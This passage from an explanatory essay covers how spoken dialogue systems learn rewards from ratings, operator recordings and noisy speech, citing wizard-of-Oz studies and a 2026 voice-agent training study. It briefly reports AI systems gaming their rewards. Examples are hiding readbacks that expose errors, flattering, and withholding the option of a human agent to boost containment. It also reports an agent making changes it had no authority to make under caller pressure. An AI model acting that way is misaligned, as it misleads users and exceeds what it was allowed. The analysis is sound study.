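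Both algorithms were tested on 740 calls to a system that booked technician visits for people with telephone faults. Callers had rated each call from −1 to 1. In 200 calls not used for training, the total reward differed from the caller's rating by an average of 0.31 for the first algorithm and 0.29 for the second.

The largest errors occurred because some callers accepted an appointment other than the one they had planned and rated the call poorly. The system could not distinguish these calls from successful ones, because both ended in the state "appointment booked". The learned rewards were therefore too high for the wrong bookings and too low for the right ones. When the researchers replaced the ratings with a score computed from things the system could observe, the average errors were only 0.03 and 0.07. This suggests that the algorithms could divide up a score well enough, and that the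 errors came mostly from the system's limited information about the call.

Hanging up was also ambiguous. Both algorithms had misjudged every call that ended with a hang-up, so the researchers had to add a separate state for it. They mention an example from Paek and Roberto Pieraccini in which a caller to an airline hangs up, perhaps out of frustration or because they have heard the price they wanted to know.

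A second study, *Reward Shaping for Statistical Optimisation of Dialogue Management* (El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin, 2013), used simulated callers to a restaurant guide and scored the conversations with a formula instead of a person. For each of three search criteria, the formula added 0.25 points if it was correct, subtracted 0.75 if it was wrong, and subtracted 3 if it was left empty. It also subtracted 0.015 for each turn. The algorithms learned from 600 conversations. When the other 1,700 were ranked by learned reward and by the formula's score, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.81 for the first algorithm and 0.84 for the second, where 1 would be a perfect match.

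These correlations are weak evidence about human ratings. The researchers explain that the correlations are high because the system's states record nearly everything in the formula. They also trained policies on each reward. After 600 conversations, the policy trained on the first algorithm's reward averaged 0.13 on the scoring formula, compared with 0.06 for the second algorithm's and 0.01 for a policy that received the whole score at the end. Spreading the score may have helped, but each average had a margin of error of about 0.1, which is too large to be sure.

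### Noisy scores

El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016) worked out how much scoring error the second algorithm can tolerate in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume each score is the conversation's true total reward plus a random error that averages zero. Under this and some technical assumptions, they prove that the mean squared error of the learned reward shrinks in proportion to the number of features divided by the number of scored conversations. A reward with ten times as many features therefore needs roughly ten times as many conversations for the same accuracy.

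Another experiment examined when it is worth paying someone to score recordings instead of inferring a reward from the behaviour in them. In small artificial decision problems, the score-based method and two standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, which did not use the scores, received the same 500 recordings. The standard algorithms did as well only when the demonstrator acted optimally in about 55% of states for one algorithm and 80% for the other. With 300 recordings, the figures were 40% and 60%. So a company might not need scores if its operators are excellent, but it has good reason to collect them if its recorded calls are mediocre. It is unclear how far this carries over to conversations, because the problems had only 100 states and the simulated scorer was designed to meet the theorem's assumption about errors.

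A test closer to practice used 1,734 conversations with an appointment system that people had rated from 1 to 10. A model learned to predict these ratings from the number of turns, speech recognition results and task completion. The model then scored simulated conversations, and a policy learned from the scores.

| Policy | Predicted rating | Turns | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 8.27 | 6.5 | 0.88 |
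| Learned from 1,500 scored conversations | 8.45 | 4.8 | 0.79 |

Task completion in these simulations measures how well the agreed appointment suited the user and, with half the weight, the system. The learned policy lowered task completion by about 10% but still got a higher predicted rating, because its conversations were shorter. El Asri and colleagues regard this as a better compromise, and they may be right, since people dislike long calls. But no users rated these shorter conversations and the less convenient appointments they led to. The predicted ratings come from a regression on earlier conversations, and the learned policy gave up more task completion for shorter conversations than a hand-written system had.

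### Which of two conversations was better?

People also use rating scales differently. One person might give a 7 to a conversation that another would give a 5, and a regression on the raw numbers would treat that difference between people as a difference between conversations. In *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control*, Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami (2012) used annotators' scores only to determine which of two conversations was better, then looked for a reward function that put the pairs in the same order. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can't use these differences in quality because it assumes that all the recorded conversations are equally good examples. Sugiyama and colleagues report that their method outperformed the algorithms they compared it with.

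Developers of chat assistants commonly connect comparisons to a reward with this formula:

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)]))

If A's reward is 2 higher than B's, people should choose A about 88% of the time. If the two rewards are equal, they should choose each half the time. Training adjusts R until these probabilities fit people's actual choices. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so a judge can be generous or harsh without affecting the result, as long as the same judge compares both.

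Comparisons between dialogues are hard to collect by telephone. As El Asri and colleagues pointed out in 2013, a caller who rates one call has not compared it with another. To get a comparison, either the same person has to call several times, or an outsider who does not know what the caller wanted has to judge the recordings. A chat assistant makes comparison much easier because it can show two answers to the same question side by side. Longer exchanges are still hard to compare, because the user's second message depends on the first answer.

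### When the task failed and the user was happy

The Cambridge group that trained the restaurant-finding system mentioned earlier wanted it to learn from live conversations, which meant deciding after every call whether to award the 20 points for success. Su, Gašić and Young (2018) explain in *Reward estimation for dialogue policy optimisation* why neither the assigned task nor the user's opinion was a reliable basis for that decision.

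In a typical task, a paid user had to find an expensive restaurant that serves English food and ask for its phone number and address. In one example from the group's work, the user gets a restaurant's name and phone number, thanks the system and hangs up. The user reports success, but the objective check records a failure because the user never asked for the address. The system had answered everything the user asked, so penalizing it for this call would train the policy incorrectly. Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015) report in *Learning from Real Users* that paid users departed from their task in this way at least 20% of the time.

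Users' own reports are unreliable for other reasons. Some paid users answer without much attention, and some worry that a negative answer will affect their payment. People who actually need a restaurant often don't want to stay on the line to give feedback, and those who do may say all went well to be polite.

The group's earlier solution kept only the calls in which the objective check matched the user's rating. This was wasteful, since it took about 850 calls to get 500 usable ones. The method also requires an assigned task, which real callers don't have.

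The 2015 study replaced both judgements with a recurrent neural network that estimates whether a conversation succeeded. After each turn, the network receives 617 numbers that describe the user's most likely dialogue act, the belief state, the system's action and the turn number. It uses them to update a summary of the conversation that it carries from turn to turn. At the end it produces a probability of success, and the system awards the 20 points if this is above one half.

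The training examples came from simulated users. Besides costing less, simulated users never leave out part of their task, so if the objective check records a failure, the system really did fail to supply something the user had asked for. Su and colleagues expected a network trained on these examples to recognise the same failure in calls with real people, even though it isn't given their goals. With 18,000 training conversations, the network labelled over 93% of new simulated conversations correctly. It also did reasonably well with only 1,000.

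The group then trained policies from scratch with paid users, using 500 calls for each policy. In a further 600 calls, users reported success 89.5% of the time with the policies trained on the network's estimates, and 84.9% of the time with those trained on calls where both checks agreed. The standard errors were about 2 percentage points, so the policies trained on the estimates were probably no worse and may have been better. Training them also didn't require discarding calls or knowing anyone's task, but it did require a simulator, which is expensive to build and only roughly resembles real callers.

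### Asking for a rating only when it helps

*On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that learns without a simulator. The system learns what success looks like from users' answers to one question, "Did you find all the information you were looking for?", while it learns its policy. It asks the question only after calls it can't confidently classify as successful or not, and it allows for some answers being wrong.

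The first step turns each conversation, whatever its length, into a list of 64 numbers. One network compresses the conversation into this list, and a second tries to reconstruct the conversation from it. Training reduces the reconstruction errors, so the list comes to capture the conversation's main features. The researchers used 8,565 earlier conversations for this step, none of which needed labels.

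The second step predicts success with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function from examples and also gives the uncertainty of each estimate. It assumes that similar conversations have similar outcomes. The following function defines how strongly the outcomes of two conversations d and d′ should go together:

k(d, d′) = p² · exp(−‖d − d′‖² / 2l²) + σₙ²

The first term is large when the two lists of numbers are close and falls towards zero as they move apart. The value l sets how quickly it falls, and p sets how much outcomes vary overall. The last term allows for wrong answers and applies only when a conversation is compared with itself. It keeps the method from trying to account for every rating. If twenty very similar conversations received a "yes" and one received a "no", the "no" is probably a mistake, and it barely changes the estimate.

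For a new conversation, the method produces a best estimate μ and an uncertainty σ², and combines them into a probability of success:

P(success) = Φ( μ / √(1 + σ²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the estimate μ is 1.5, the probability of success is 92% when the system has data from many similar calls and σ² is 0.1, but only 77% when it has data from few and σ² is 3. The system asks the user for a rating whenever the probability is between 15% and 85%, so it would ask only in the second case. At the start it asks after every call, and it narrows the range to these limits over the first 50 calls.

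If the user answers, that answer updates the success model and determines whether the policy gets its 20 points. Otherwise, the model's prediction determines whether the policy gets them.

The researchers compared four sources for the success judgement by training three policies with each. The table shows the percentage of users who reported success, with standard errors.

| Source of the success judgement | Calls 400–500 | Calls 500–850 |
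|---|---|---|
| Only calls where task check and user agree | 85.0 ± 2.1 | – |
| Neural network trained on simulated users | 89.0 ± 1.8 | – |
| Every user's answer, taken as given | 90.7 ± 1.7 | 87.1 ± 1.0 |
| Gaussian process with selective questions | 91.7 ± 1.6 | 90.9 ± 0.9 |

After 400 to 500 calls, the last three systems performed too similarly to rank. With further training, the Gaussian process system performed as well as before, while the system that treated every answer as correct got worse, and the difference between them was statistically significant. Su and colleagues attribute this to the Gaussian process allowing for wrong answers. That is plausible, but the two systems also differed in how often they asked users for ratings, so the experiment did not isolate the cause.

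The reduction in ratings is clearer. Over 2,550 calls and three policies, the system asked for 454 ratings, about 150 per policy, and did not ask in the other 82% of calls. For a commercial service, this may matter more than the gain of a few points in success, because being asked for a rating at the end of a call annoys some users.

In the 2,096 calls where the system did not ask, the researchers still compared its prediction with the user's opinion. It recognised practically all of the 1,892 calls that users considered successful, but only 52% of the 204 that users considered failures. So in roughly 100 calls, the policy received 20 points even though the user had not got the information they wanted. Su and colleagues attribute the missed failures to a shortage of failures to learn from as the policy improved. Asking selectively makes this shortage harder to repair, because once the model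 is confident that some type of call succeeds, the system stops asking about it and users can no longer correct the model if it is wrong.

### What a satisfied user knows

The Cambridge comparison measured success by asking users, so it shares a limitation with the ratings. A user can report that the system gave them a phone number, but not whether the number was correct.

Users' satisfaction can follow their belief that they succeeded more closely than their actual success. In the recorded conversations of the SACTI-1 corpus, users sought tourist information from wizards who worked under simulated speech recognition errors. In a regression, users' belief that they had succeeded explained 52% of the variance in their satisfaction, while measured success explained 24%. This is unsurprising, because the users never learned whether the information they had received was correct. For ELVIS, Walker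 used perceived success in the formula because earlier results had suggested that it predicts satisfaction better than an objective check of the answers.

The telephone customers who got the wrong appointment, by contrast, knew which date they had planned, so they could see the mistake, and their ratings fell. Ratings are informative about mistakes that users can notice before giving them. In the flight example, a caller who hears "You are booked to Austin" will object if they wanted Boston. If the system doesn't mention the destination, the same caller may hang up content and discover the error on the ticket. A policy trained on ratings at the end of the call would then learn that reading back the booking lowers its score, because the readback lengthens the call and exposes errors.

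Collecting more ratings does not correct errors that mostly push scores in the same direction. The proof by El Asri and colleagues assumes that errors in the scores average out to zero, and the noise term in the Cambridge model treats a wrong answer as an occasional slip. Both assumptions fit accidental errors, such as pressing the wrong key. But if most people who receive a wrong phone number say that they found what they were looking for, a larger sample only makes the model more certain that those dialogues succeeded. Politeness also biases ratings, because it raises scores much more often than it lowers them. Flattery can raise scores too, but a system that learns to flatter is exploiting what users like, which is a separate problem from noise.

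Developers can estimate satisfaction from what users do during the conversation instead of asking them to rate it at the end. In Walker's regression, for example, more interruptions went with lower satisfaction. But when six new users tried the learned policy, interruptions rose from 3.7 to 7.8 per call, and satisfaction also rose. The new policy started reading the first message straight away, and callers who didn't want to hear it could talk over it. They were probably interrupting to skip messages, whereas before, interruptions had more often been a sign of impatience.

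Users of a chat assistant give similar signals when they rephrase a question, complain about an answer or stop replying. A user may rephrase a question because the answer missed the point, or because it was good enough to show them what to ask next. Complaints are easier to interpret and often identify the fault, but they come only from users who noticed one. These signals require no extra effort from users, so a developer can collect far more of them than ratings. However, the interruptions in ELVIS show that the meaning of such signals can change when the policy changes. A reward fitted to the old system's conversations may therefore need new ratings to remain valid for the new system.

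## What changes when the machine mishears and the operator does not?

An operator and a machine can have exactly the same goal and still need different policies, because one of them hears better. An invented call shows how large the difference can be. A caller wants to fly to either Austin or Boston. Booking the right city earns 20 and booking the wrong one loses 20. A confirming question costs c and always settles the matter. If the listener hears the city correctly with probability p, the two options are worth:

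book at once: 20p − 20(1 − p) = 40p − 20

ask first: 20 − c

Booking at once therefore makes sense only if c is at least 40(1 − p). Suppose the true penalty for a question is 1, and the operator hears the city correctly 99% of the time and the machine 70%.

| Listener | Hears the city correctly | Book at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 99% | 19.6 | 19 |
| Machine | 70% | 8 | 19 |

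The operator should book at once, but the machine should ask first. A machine that copied the operator would earn 8 points per call instead of 19.

### The wrong cost from the right behaviour

Suppose an analyst wants to infer c, the cost of a question, from records in which the operator always books at once. If the company kept the recogniser's text but not the sound, the analyst may assume that the operator worked from that text, with p at 0.7. Booking at once then makes sense only if c is at least 12, which is twelve times its real value. A machine trained with c slightly above 12 would also book at once and would send three callers in ten to the wrong city.

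Fixing the penalty for a question in advance only moves the error to the value of a wrong ticket. An analyst who knows that the penalty is 1, but still puts p at 0.7, can explain the operator's behaviour only by valuing a wrong ticket at +16.7 or more, which would make it seem nearly as good as a right one.

With the correct p of 0.99, the analyst can infer only that c, the penalty for asking a question, is at least 0.4. That range includes both 1, where the machine should ask, and 15, where it should book at once. The analyst cannot tell from recordings of clear lines which value is right.

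The noisily rational model, in which better actions are only more probable, can get more out of the same line. In this call it gives:

log-odds of booking at once = α · [c − 40(1 − p)]

With α at 0.85 and c at 1, the operator books at once in about 62% of calls and asks in the rest. An analyst who knows α and p can recover c = 1 from that percentage, but one who wrongly assumes p is 0.7 estimates c at 12.6. More recordings would not reduce the error of 11.6, because it comes entirely from the wrong p.

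If an operator always takes the better option, calls where the operator is less certain would narrow the range, as in the earlier booking example. If the same operator asks when 95% sure of the city, the penalty for a question can be at most 2. Bad telephone lines produce such calls, but a recording doesn't show how sure the operator was. Researchers have more control if the operator reads the recogniser's text instead of listening to the caller.

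### Operators who read instead of listening

In 1999, Teresa Zollo studied seven pairs of people who had to plan an evacuation. Passonneau, Epstein and colleagues report in *Learning about Voice Search for Spoken Dialogue Systems* that the word error rate was 30% and that the wizards, or human operators, received 227 incorrect recognition results. The wizards indicated that they had not understood for only 35% of these. They ignored words that had nothing to do with the evacuation and guessed at others from their sound.

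In a larger experiment in 2003, Skantze's *Exploring Human Error Handling Strategies* paired eight operators with eight users, who had to find their way across a simulated campus. The operator had a map of the whole campus but could not see where the user was. The operator read the recogniser's text of the user's words on a screen, with the less certain words in paler grey. The users knew they were talking to a person, although a device distorted the operator's voice. In 40 conversations the word error rate was about 42%, but the pairs completed 80% of the tasks within ten minutes.

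The operators rarely acted on a wrong interpretation, but there were many utterances they could not interpret at all. When this happened, they carried on with the directions, said that they had not understood, or asked about the user's surroundings, each about equally often. In one exchange, the user said "I pass the wooden house now", but the operator read "yes crossing address now". The operator asked whether the user could see a restaurant sign, which checked the operator's guess about the user's location without going back to what the user had said.

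After asking about the surroundings, the operator failed to understand the user's next utterance significantly less often than usual. The other two responses made no measurable difference. Users felt less successful the more often the operator admitted not understanding them. The number of utterances the operator actually failed to understand had no such effect, and most users said afterwards that the operator had almost always understood them. A reward fitted to these users' opinions would penalise admitting a failure to understand, but not the failure itself.

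Later papers cite a figure of 5% for this experiment but disagree about what it measures. Passonneau and colleagues write that the operators signalled misunderstanding 5% of the time. Ligorio, Epstein and Passonneau, in *Wizards' Dialogue Strategies to Handle Noisy Speech Recognition*, write that misunderstanding occurred 5% of the time. The first version would describe the operators' behaviour, and the second how well they understood what was said. Skantze's 2003 paper does not give the 5% figure and shows the proportions in a chart without numbers, but it reports that very few utterances led to misunderstandings, which fits the second version better.

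### When the answer is misheard too

The worked call assumes that a question always settles the matter, but on a noisy line it may not, because the caller's answer has to pass through the same recogniser. Williams and Young measured how the value of a question changes with noise in *Characterizing Task-Oriented Dialog using a Simulated ASR Channel*. They recorded the 144 tourist-information conversations of the SACTI-1 corpus, whose satisfaction ratings came up earlier. A typist transcribed the user's words and a program then added errors at one of four levels, though both the user and the wizard believed that the user was speaking to a recogniser.

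| Word error rate per turn | Conversations | Completed within the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 83% |
| 32% | 48 | 83% |
| 46% | 48 | 77% |
| 63% | 24 | 42% |

The wizards' performance fell surprisingly little at error rates up to 46%. At 32% and 46%, they accepted a wrong interpretation in 5% to 15% of turns. At 63%, they did so in 30% of turns and understood the user fully or partly in only 35%.

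Williams and Young then looked at what wizards did when they knew something had gone wrong. Some tried to repair the problem, for example by asking the user to repeat or stating what they thought the user meant. Others asked a new question about the task, much as Skantze's operators did. At the 46% level, a task question led to full understanding of the next turn significantly more often than a repair did. At 63%, task questions led to significantly more misunderstandings that the wizard did not notice, and to fewer that the wizard flagged. At that level, wizards had so little reliable text to check a guess against that those who moved on had probably often guessed wrong.

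Users seldom correct these mistakes. After the wizard accepted a wrong interpretation, at most about one user turn in five contained an explicit sign of trouble, while far more contained another request. So if a system books the wrong city, the caller may not object.

The worked call can include this by letting the listener hear the answer correctly with probability q. If the listener then books whichever city the answer indicates, asking is worth 40q − 20 − c, and it beats booking at once only if:

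c < 40(q − p)

When q is 1, this is the original rule. Confirmation questions help partly because "yes" and "no" are easier to recognise than city names. Williams reported AT&T recognition rates of 92.1% for yes/no answers and 77.6% for a city and state. At those rates, a question is worth asking if its penalty is below 5.8. Assuming that questions always work would put this limit at 9.0.

Very heavy noise can make a question not worth asking even when its penalty is small. If p is 0.70 and q is 0.72, a question gains only 0.8 points, so a wizard who knows that the penalty is 1 should book at once. An analyst who knows that the wizard saw only text, but assumes that questions always work, would again conclude that the penalty is at least 12. Giving the wizard the recogniser's text corrects the analyst's mistake about hearing the city, but the analyst still needs to know how well the wizard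 expected to understand the answer.

### Removing one ability at a time

In these experiments the wizards lost their hearing but kept every other human ability, including the freedom to say whatever they liked. If such a wizard does better than a machine, it is hard to tell why. Levin and Passonneau, in *A WOz Variant with Contrastive Conditions*, proposed in 2006 to remove the wizard's abilities in steps and to compare the results at each step. Their intended application was a telephone service for a New York library that lends audio and Braille books. The proposal has six conditions:

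| Dialogue manager | Wizard receives the machine's input but acts freely | Wizard is also limited to the machine's actions | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | B | C |
| Improved | D | E | F |

Comparing A with B shows how much the machine's limited set of actions hurts performance. If the wizard in A does much better, designers should give the machine more things to say. The wizard in B and the machine in C have the same input and actions, so a large gap between them must come from how they choose what to do. The researchers would then look for parts of the conversation that the wizard used and the machine did not. After improving the dialogue manager, they would repeat the three conditions to see whether the gap had closed. Levin and Passonneau planned to measure task success, time and user satisfaction, but their paper presents the design without results.

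None of the six conditions includes a wizard who hears the caller. The Loqui project, which took up the idea, added one at the start of its range. Someone inferring a reward needs that condition most. If the same operators never confirm the city when they listen but often confirm it when they read the recognizer's output, the analyst can attribute the change to hearing, and the two sets of calls give an upper and a lower bound on the penalty for asking a question.

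This works only if asking a question is equally burdensome in both conditions, which is doubtful. *A Framework for Dialogue Data Collection with a Simulated ASR Channel*, by Stuttle, Williams and Young, describes the delays in the system that produced SACTI-1. The typist usually needed a few seconds after each user utterance, and the program took another second or two to add errors. Every question therefore took longer than on an ordinary telephone, and a sensible wizard might have asked fewer for that reason.

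### The same text, different readers

An operator who reads the recogniser's text gets the same words as the machine but does not have the same p, because people are good at working out what a speaker probably meant.

A pilot study for Loqui tested this on book titles. In *Help Me Understand You*, Passonneau, Epstein and Gordon deliberately made a recogniser perform badly and gave its output to three undergraduates, who had a searchable list of all 71,166 titles in the library and unlimited time. The output for *Into the Night* was "Into than 9", and for *Map of Bones* it was "Nah don't bones". Excluding the few titles that the recogniser got exactly right, the students identified 67%, 72% and 72%, although roughly three quarters of the words were wrong.

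The students looked for matching words, especially rare ones, and compared lengths, word order, sounds and meanings. A program could use any of these cues, and the researchers wanted to build them into one. But given the same text, a dialogue manager that used only exact word matches would have been much less sure of the title than the students were. The students had no caller waiting, so the study shows what people can extract from bad text, but not how much they would extract during a call.

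The word error rate is a poor guide to what a reader will understand. Stuttle and colleagues generated errors by swapping sounds that recognisers confuse and then favouring plausible sequences of words. When they gave plausibility too little weight, they got text like "weigh two" for "way to", which counts as two errors but is easy to read. They also found that replacing, dropping and adding words at random made a language-understanding program lose more of the meaning than an equal number of real recognition errors did.

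Stuttle and colleagues noticed that a wizard cannot process all the confidence scores and other numbers that a program can use. The machine may therefore be the better judge of a single unclear word with no context, but the person is usually better when there is a whole conversation to draw on.

In the worked call, suppose the text alone gives Austin a 70% probability, but the caller has mentioned a conference at the University of Texas. A wizard who knows that the university is in Austin might be 95% sure and book at once, which makes sense if the penalty for asking a question is at least 2. An analyst who takes p from the recogniser would still infer a penalty of at least 12, even though the recogniser captured everything the wizard heard.

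Labelling the recordings doesn't solve this. *Exploring non-understanding recovery*, a longer account of the campus experiment, explains that an utterance counted as understood if the operator continued with one interpretation of it, even if the operator was only testing a guess. So the labels record what the operator acted on, and the analyst still has to estimate how sure the operator was.

### Seven wizards and one scoring rule

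Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the operator chose well. In the paper on selective ratings, Su and colleagues argued that there is no reason to suppose a wizard acts optimally, "especially at high noise levels". Their paper does not test this, but the main library experiment can, because its researchers set the reward themselves.

In that experiment, seven computer science students took turns as wizards and handled 4,172 requests for books. The word error rate averaged 71%. The wizard sent the recognised text to the library database, which returned a list of similar titles. For "roll dwell", it returned *Cromwell*, *Robert Lowell* and *Road to Wealth*, and the last was correct. The wizard could offer a title firmly or tentatively, ask a question, or give up. A correct title earned 1 point, a thoughtful question earned half a point, and a wrong title lost 1 point. Taken at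 face value, these scores make offering a title better than asking a question only if the wizard is more than 75% sure of the title.

In 28% of requests, the right title was missing from the list, or the wizard had to ask or give up for a similar reason. The table shows the two most accurate wizards and the least accurate one.

| Wizard | Correct decisions | Offered the first title on the list | Held back when that was correct |
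|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 85.5% | 70% | 64% |
| Second | 81.3% | 76% | 43% |
| Least accurate | 69.5% | 86% | 3% |

All seven wizards were good at finding a title that was on the list. They differed mainly in whether they noticed when the title was missing. The least accurate wizard almost always offered something, even though the screen showed after every request whether the choice had been right. An analyst who assumed that this wizard was choosing well would infer that wrong titles did little harm or that asking questions carried a large penalty. Both conclusions contradict the scores the researchers gave.

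This supports Su and colleagues and also shows a limit of the noisily rational model, which allows only for random mistakes. The wizards' mistakes were mostly in the same direction, with six of the seven holding back less than half the time when they should have. Under the model, this shared bad habit would count as something the wizards wanted.

Passonneau and colleagues recommend learning from the best wizard instead of the average one. They trained a decision tree, which predicts a choice through a series of yes-or-no tests, on each wizard's behaviour. Only the most accurate wizard's tree could predict when she would ask a question. Some of its tests used measurements she could not see, such as a score for how well the sound matched the recogniser's model. A machine may therefore be able to reproduce a person's good judgement from different evidence. But finding the best wizard requires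 a way of scoring wizards, and a company that has one already knows much of the reward it is trying to infer.

Even the best wizards may use different strategies. Ligorio and colleagues ran a follow-up with six wizards, ten callers and 913 complete calls, at an estimated word error rate of about 50%. The wizards could again search a database, and chose what to say from a fixed set of prompts. The two most successful found 2.69 and 2.54 correct books per call, out of four requested, a difference that was not significant. But the first asked 4.09 questions per book and the second 2.28. The second gave up on difficult requests more readily and went on to the next book.

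Both wizards had the same instructions and the same kind of input. Inverse reinforcement learning would probably infer a small penalty for asking questions from the first wizard's calls and a large one from the second's. Pooling their calls would produce an intermediate penalty that fit neither wizard. The least successful wizards followed a third pattern, asking more about individual words in the recogniser's text and more often asking questions before searching the database, their best source of context.

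The recogniser's accuracy also varied by caller. It worked best for one man, and 63% of his calls ended with all four books correct. For two of the women, the figures were 3% and 6%. A wizard who confirms more often with some callers may be responding to how well the recogniser handles each voice. An analyst who used one p for everybody would mistake this for a difference in how much the wizard cared about each caller's time.

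Stuttle and colleagues found that wizards became much more comfortable with their screens over the first three or four conversations, so the early recordings partly show people learning an unfamiliar job. In any case, the researchers wanted to collect varied behaviour from users and did not intend the wizards as models for a machine to follow.

### Voice agents in 2026

Word error rates of 42% or 71% look dated, and the library researchers made theirs high on purpose. Many current voice agents use a single model that takes in sound, selects an action and generates speech without producing a transcript. *SpeechGym* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed in August that mishearing is still a problem for at least some of these agents.

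The experiment used a set of customer-service tasks designed for text and ran them in both text and speech. The agent could look up and change database records, such as flight bookings. It was Qwen3-Omni, an openly available model with 30 billion parameters, and a second copy played the caller. The database, the agent's tools and the test of success stayed the same, so only the channel between caller and agent changed.

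| Problem | Speech | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Agent uses a misheard or misread value | 32% | 2% |
| Tool error, such as a failed lookup | 42% | 26% |
| Agent repeats a failing action without recovering | 29% | 18% |

In a typical failure, the agent chose the right action but got one digit of a postcode or one letter of a name wrong. The lookup failed and the agent repeated it, sometimes until the call ran out of steps. One wrong character could fail a task even when the word error rate was low, because names and order numbers make up a small share of the words and context gives little help in recognizing them.

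Developers commonly train such agents in text and add speech afterwards. During training, the agent is like the operator with the clear line: names and numbers nearly always arrive intact, so it gains little by checking them. Fan and colleagues trained the agent in speech instead. It made four attempts at each task, and training favoured the more successful ones. At first this rarely worked, because in 84% of cases all four attempts received the same score, usually zero. The researchers then added 0.1 points for every successful use of a tool and subtracted 0.1 for every failed one, which reduced that share to 0.4%.

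They then tested the agent on τ-Voice, a separately built 2026 benchmark with different voices, telephone-quality sound and a different simulated caller. It completed 53% of tasks, up from 24% before training. The share of tasks in which it recovered after mishearing something rose from 42% to 62%. It also started asking callers to spell their names, retrying searches with a corrected spelling, and looking customers up by another detail when the first failed. The reward did not specify any of these strategies, and the agent found them by practising with its own hearing. An operator who hears every name clearly would have little reason to demonstrate them.

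The size of the gain is uncertain, partly because the benchmark uses the same tasks as the training environment, although the conversations differ each time. The extra points could encourage lookups that succeed but serve no purpose, though the agent's calls became slightly shorter. All the callers were simulated, and the mishearing rates come from one model, so they don't show how often the best commercial agents mishear.

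Simulated callers also can't show how much questions bother real ones. The reward has no penalty for asking a question (c is zero), so only a limit of 50 steps and a mild discount on later rewards discourage it. A real caller might dislike spelling a long surname twice. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to check what it heard, but not how often callers would want it to.

Fan and colleagues report that τ-Voice found a steep drop in success from text to speech. Like τ-Voice, *VoiceAgentBench* (2025) and *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) test whether agents can use tools in spoken conversations, but none of these benchmarks trains the agents.

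Speech also carries information that text leaves out, and the agent did not always use it well. When a caller sounded insistent, the agent sometimes made a change it had no authority to make. Fan and colleagues suggest that pressure is more vivid in a voice than in a transcript, but they did not count how often this happened in text. Human operators hear tone too. An operator who skips a confirming question may have heard the city clearly, or may have heard that the caller was losing patience. In the second case, asking the question would have done more harm than usual, and the analyst could not tell why from a transcript.

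## When do the user, the operator and the system's owner want different things?

An operator may also skip a confirming question because a supervisor is timing the call, whether or not the operator heard the caller clearly. A system that infers its reward from recordings of such calls will learn the supervisor's wish for short calls as though it were part of good service.

The user wants a problem solved, usually with little effort. The operator mostly wants this too, but gets tired and may also have to meet a target for call length. The owner wants to serve customers cheaply or, if the product is a chatbot, to keep them coming back. These aims overlap a good deal, since a customer whose problem is solved does not call again about it and is less likely to leave. They conflict over particular decisions, such as whether to ask one more question or pass the caller to a person.

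In the earlier invented call, a right booking earned 20 points, a wrong one lost 20, and each question carried a penalty of 1 for the caller. An operator who is 95% sure of the city gains 2 points by asking, before subtracting the penalty, so asking is worthwhile. Now suppose each question also brings the operator closer to missing a target, which the operator minds as much as losing 2 points. The total penalty is now 3, so the operator books without asking. An analyst who knows exactly how well the operator heard would infer a penalty of at least 2, which is double the true penalty for the caller. This estimate accurately reflects the operator's working conditions but is a poor guide to what callers want. Fatigue has a similar effect. If operators ask fewer questions late in a shift, a reward fitted to all their calls will mistakenly include some of their tiredness as a preference.

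Each training signal comes closest to recording one party's aim:

| Training signal | Whose aim it mostly records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operators' actions | The operator's, including the employer's targets | What callers would have chosen |
| Users' ratings | The user's, at the moment of rating | Hidden errors and later consequences |
| Paid judges' comparisons | The judge's idea of a good answer, under the developer's instructions | What this particular user wanted |
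| Share of calls kept from staff | The owner's, for lower costs | Whether the problem was solved |
| Conversation length or return visits | The owner's, for use of the product | Why people stayed or returned |

A dialogue system shouldn't always give users what they want. Insistent callers who got their way with Fan and colleagues' voice agent would probably have rated those calls highly. But a company has good reasons to refuse some requests, and granting others may leave other customers worse off.

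### Calls that never reach staff

A hypothetical call centre can choose between two policies. Policy A solves 80% of calls and transfers the other 20% to staff, who solve them. Policy B solves 70% and transfers 5%, and the remaining 25% of callers hang up with their problem unsolved.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls kept from staff | 80% | 95% |
| Problems solved by the machine | 80% | 70% |
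| Problems solved by anyone | 100% | 75% |

Call centres often refer to the first measure as the containment rate. A machine that earned one point for each contained call would score higher with B, and it could reach B just by never telling callers that they may speak to a person.

Policy B may not even suit the owner. Suppose each call to staff costs the company 5 and each caller who gives up costs it L in lost business or complaints. Policy A then costs 1 per call and policy B costs 0.25 + 0.25L, so B is cheaper only if L is below 3. If customers can easily switch to a competitor, L may be much higher than 3, and the containment rate is then a poor measure of the company's own interest. If they have nowhere else to go, L may be almost zero. The containment rate then measures the company's interest fairly accurately, but that interest conflicts with what the callers want.

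Repeat calls make policy B look even better. If everyone who hung up under policy B kept calling back, with the same chance of each outcome every time, 1,000 callers would make about 1,333 calls. The containment rate would stay at 95%, while the number of contained calls would rise from 950 to about 1,267.

Industry has long used measures of this kind. *Automating spoken dialogue management design using machine learning* (Paek and Pieraccini, 2008) examined how useful machine learning could be to developers of commercial systems. Vaht's presentation of the paper, which has the same title, includes return on investment and automation rate as industry measures. It also covers a guarantee that developers must give their clients that the system will either complete the task or activate a fallback, whatever a caller says. But callers can hang up, so a system could respond to every input as specified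 and still lose a quarter of its callers.

Some people in the industry itself had doubts about containment. Tellme's *Measuring IVR Performance*, a white paper on automated telephone systems, said that businesses had judged their return by the containment rate, and it argued for counting completed tasks instead. An opinion piece in destinationCRM complained that the industry too often focused solely on keeping callers within self-service. Neither is neutral research, but both criticise a practice their readers would have recognised.

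### A reward tied to savings

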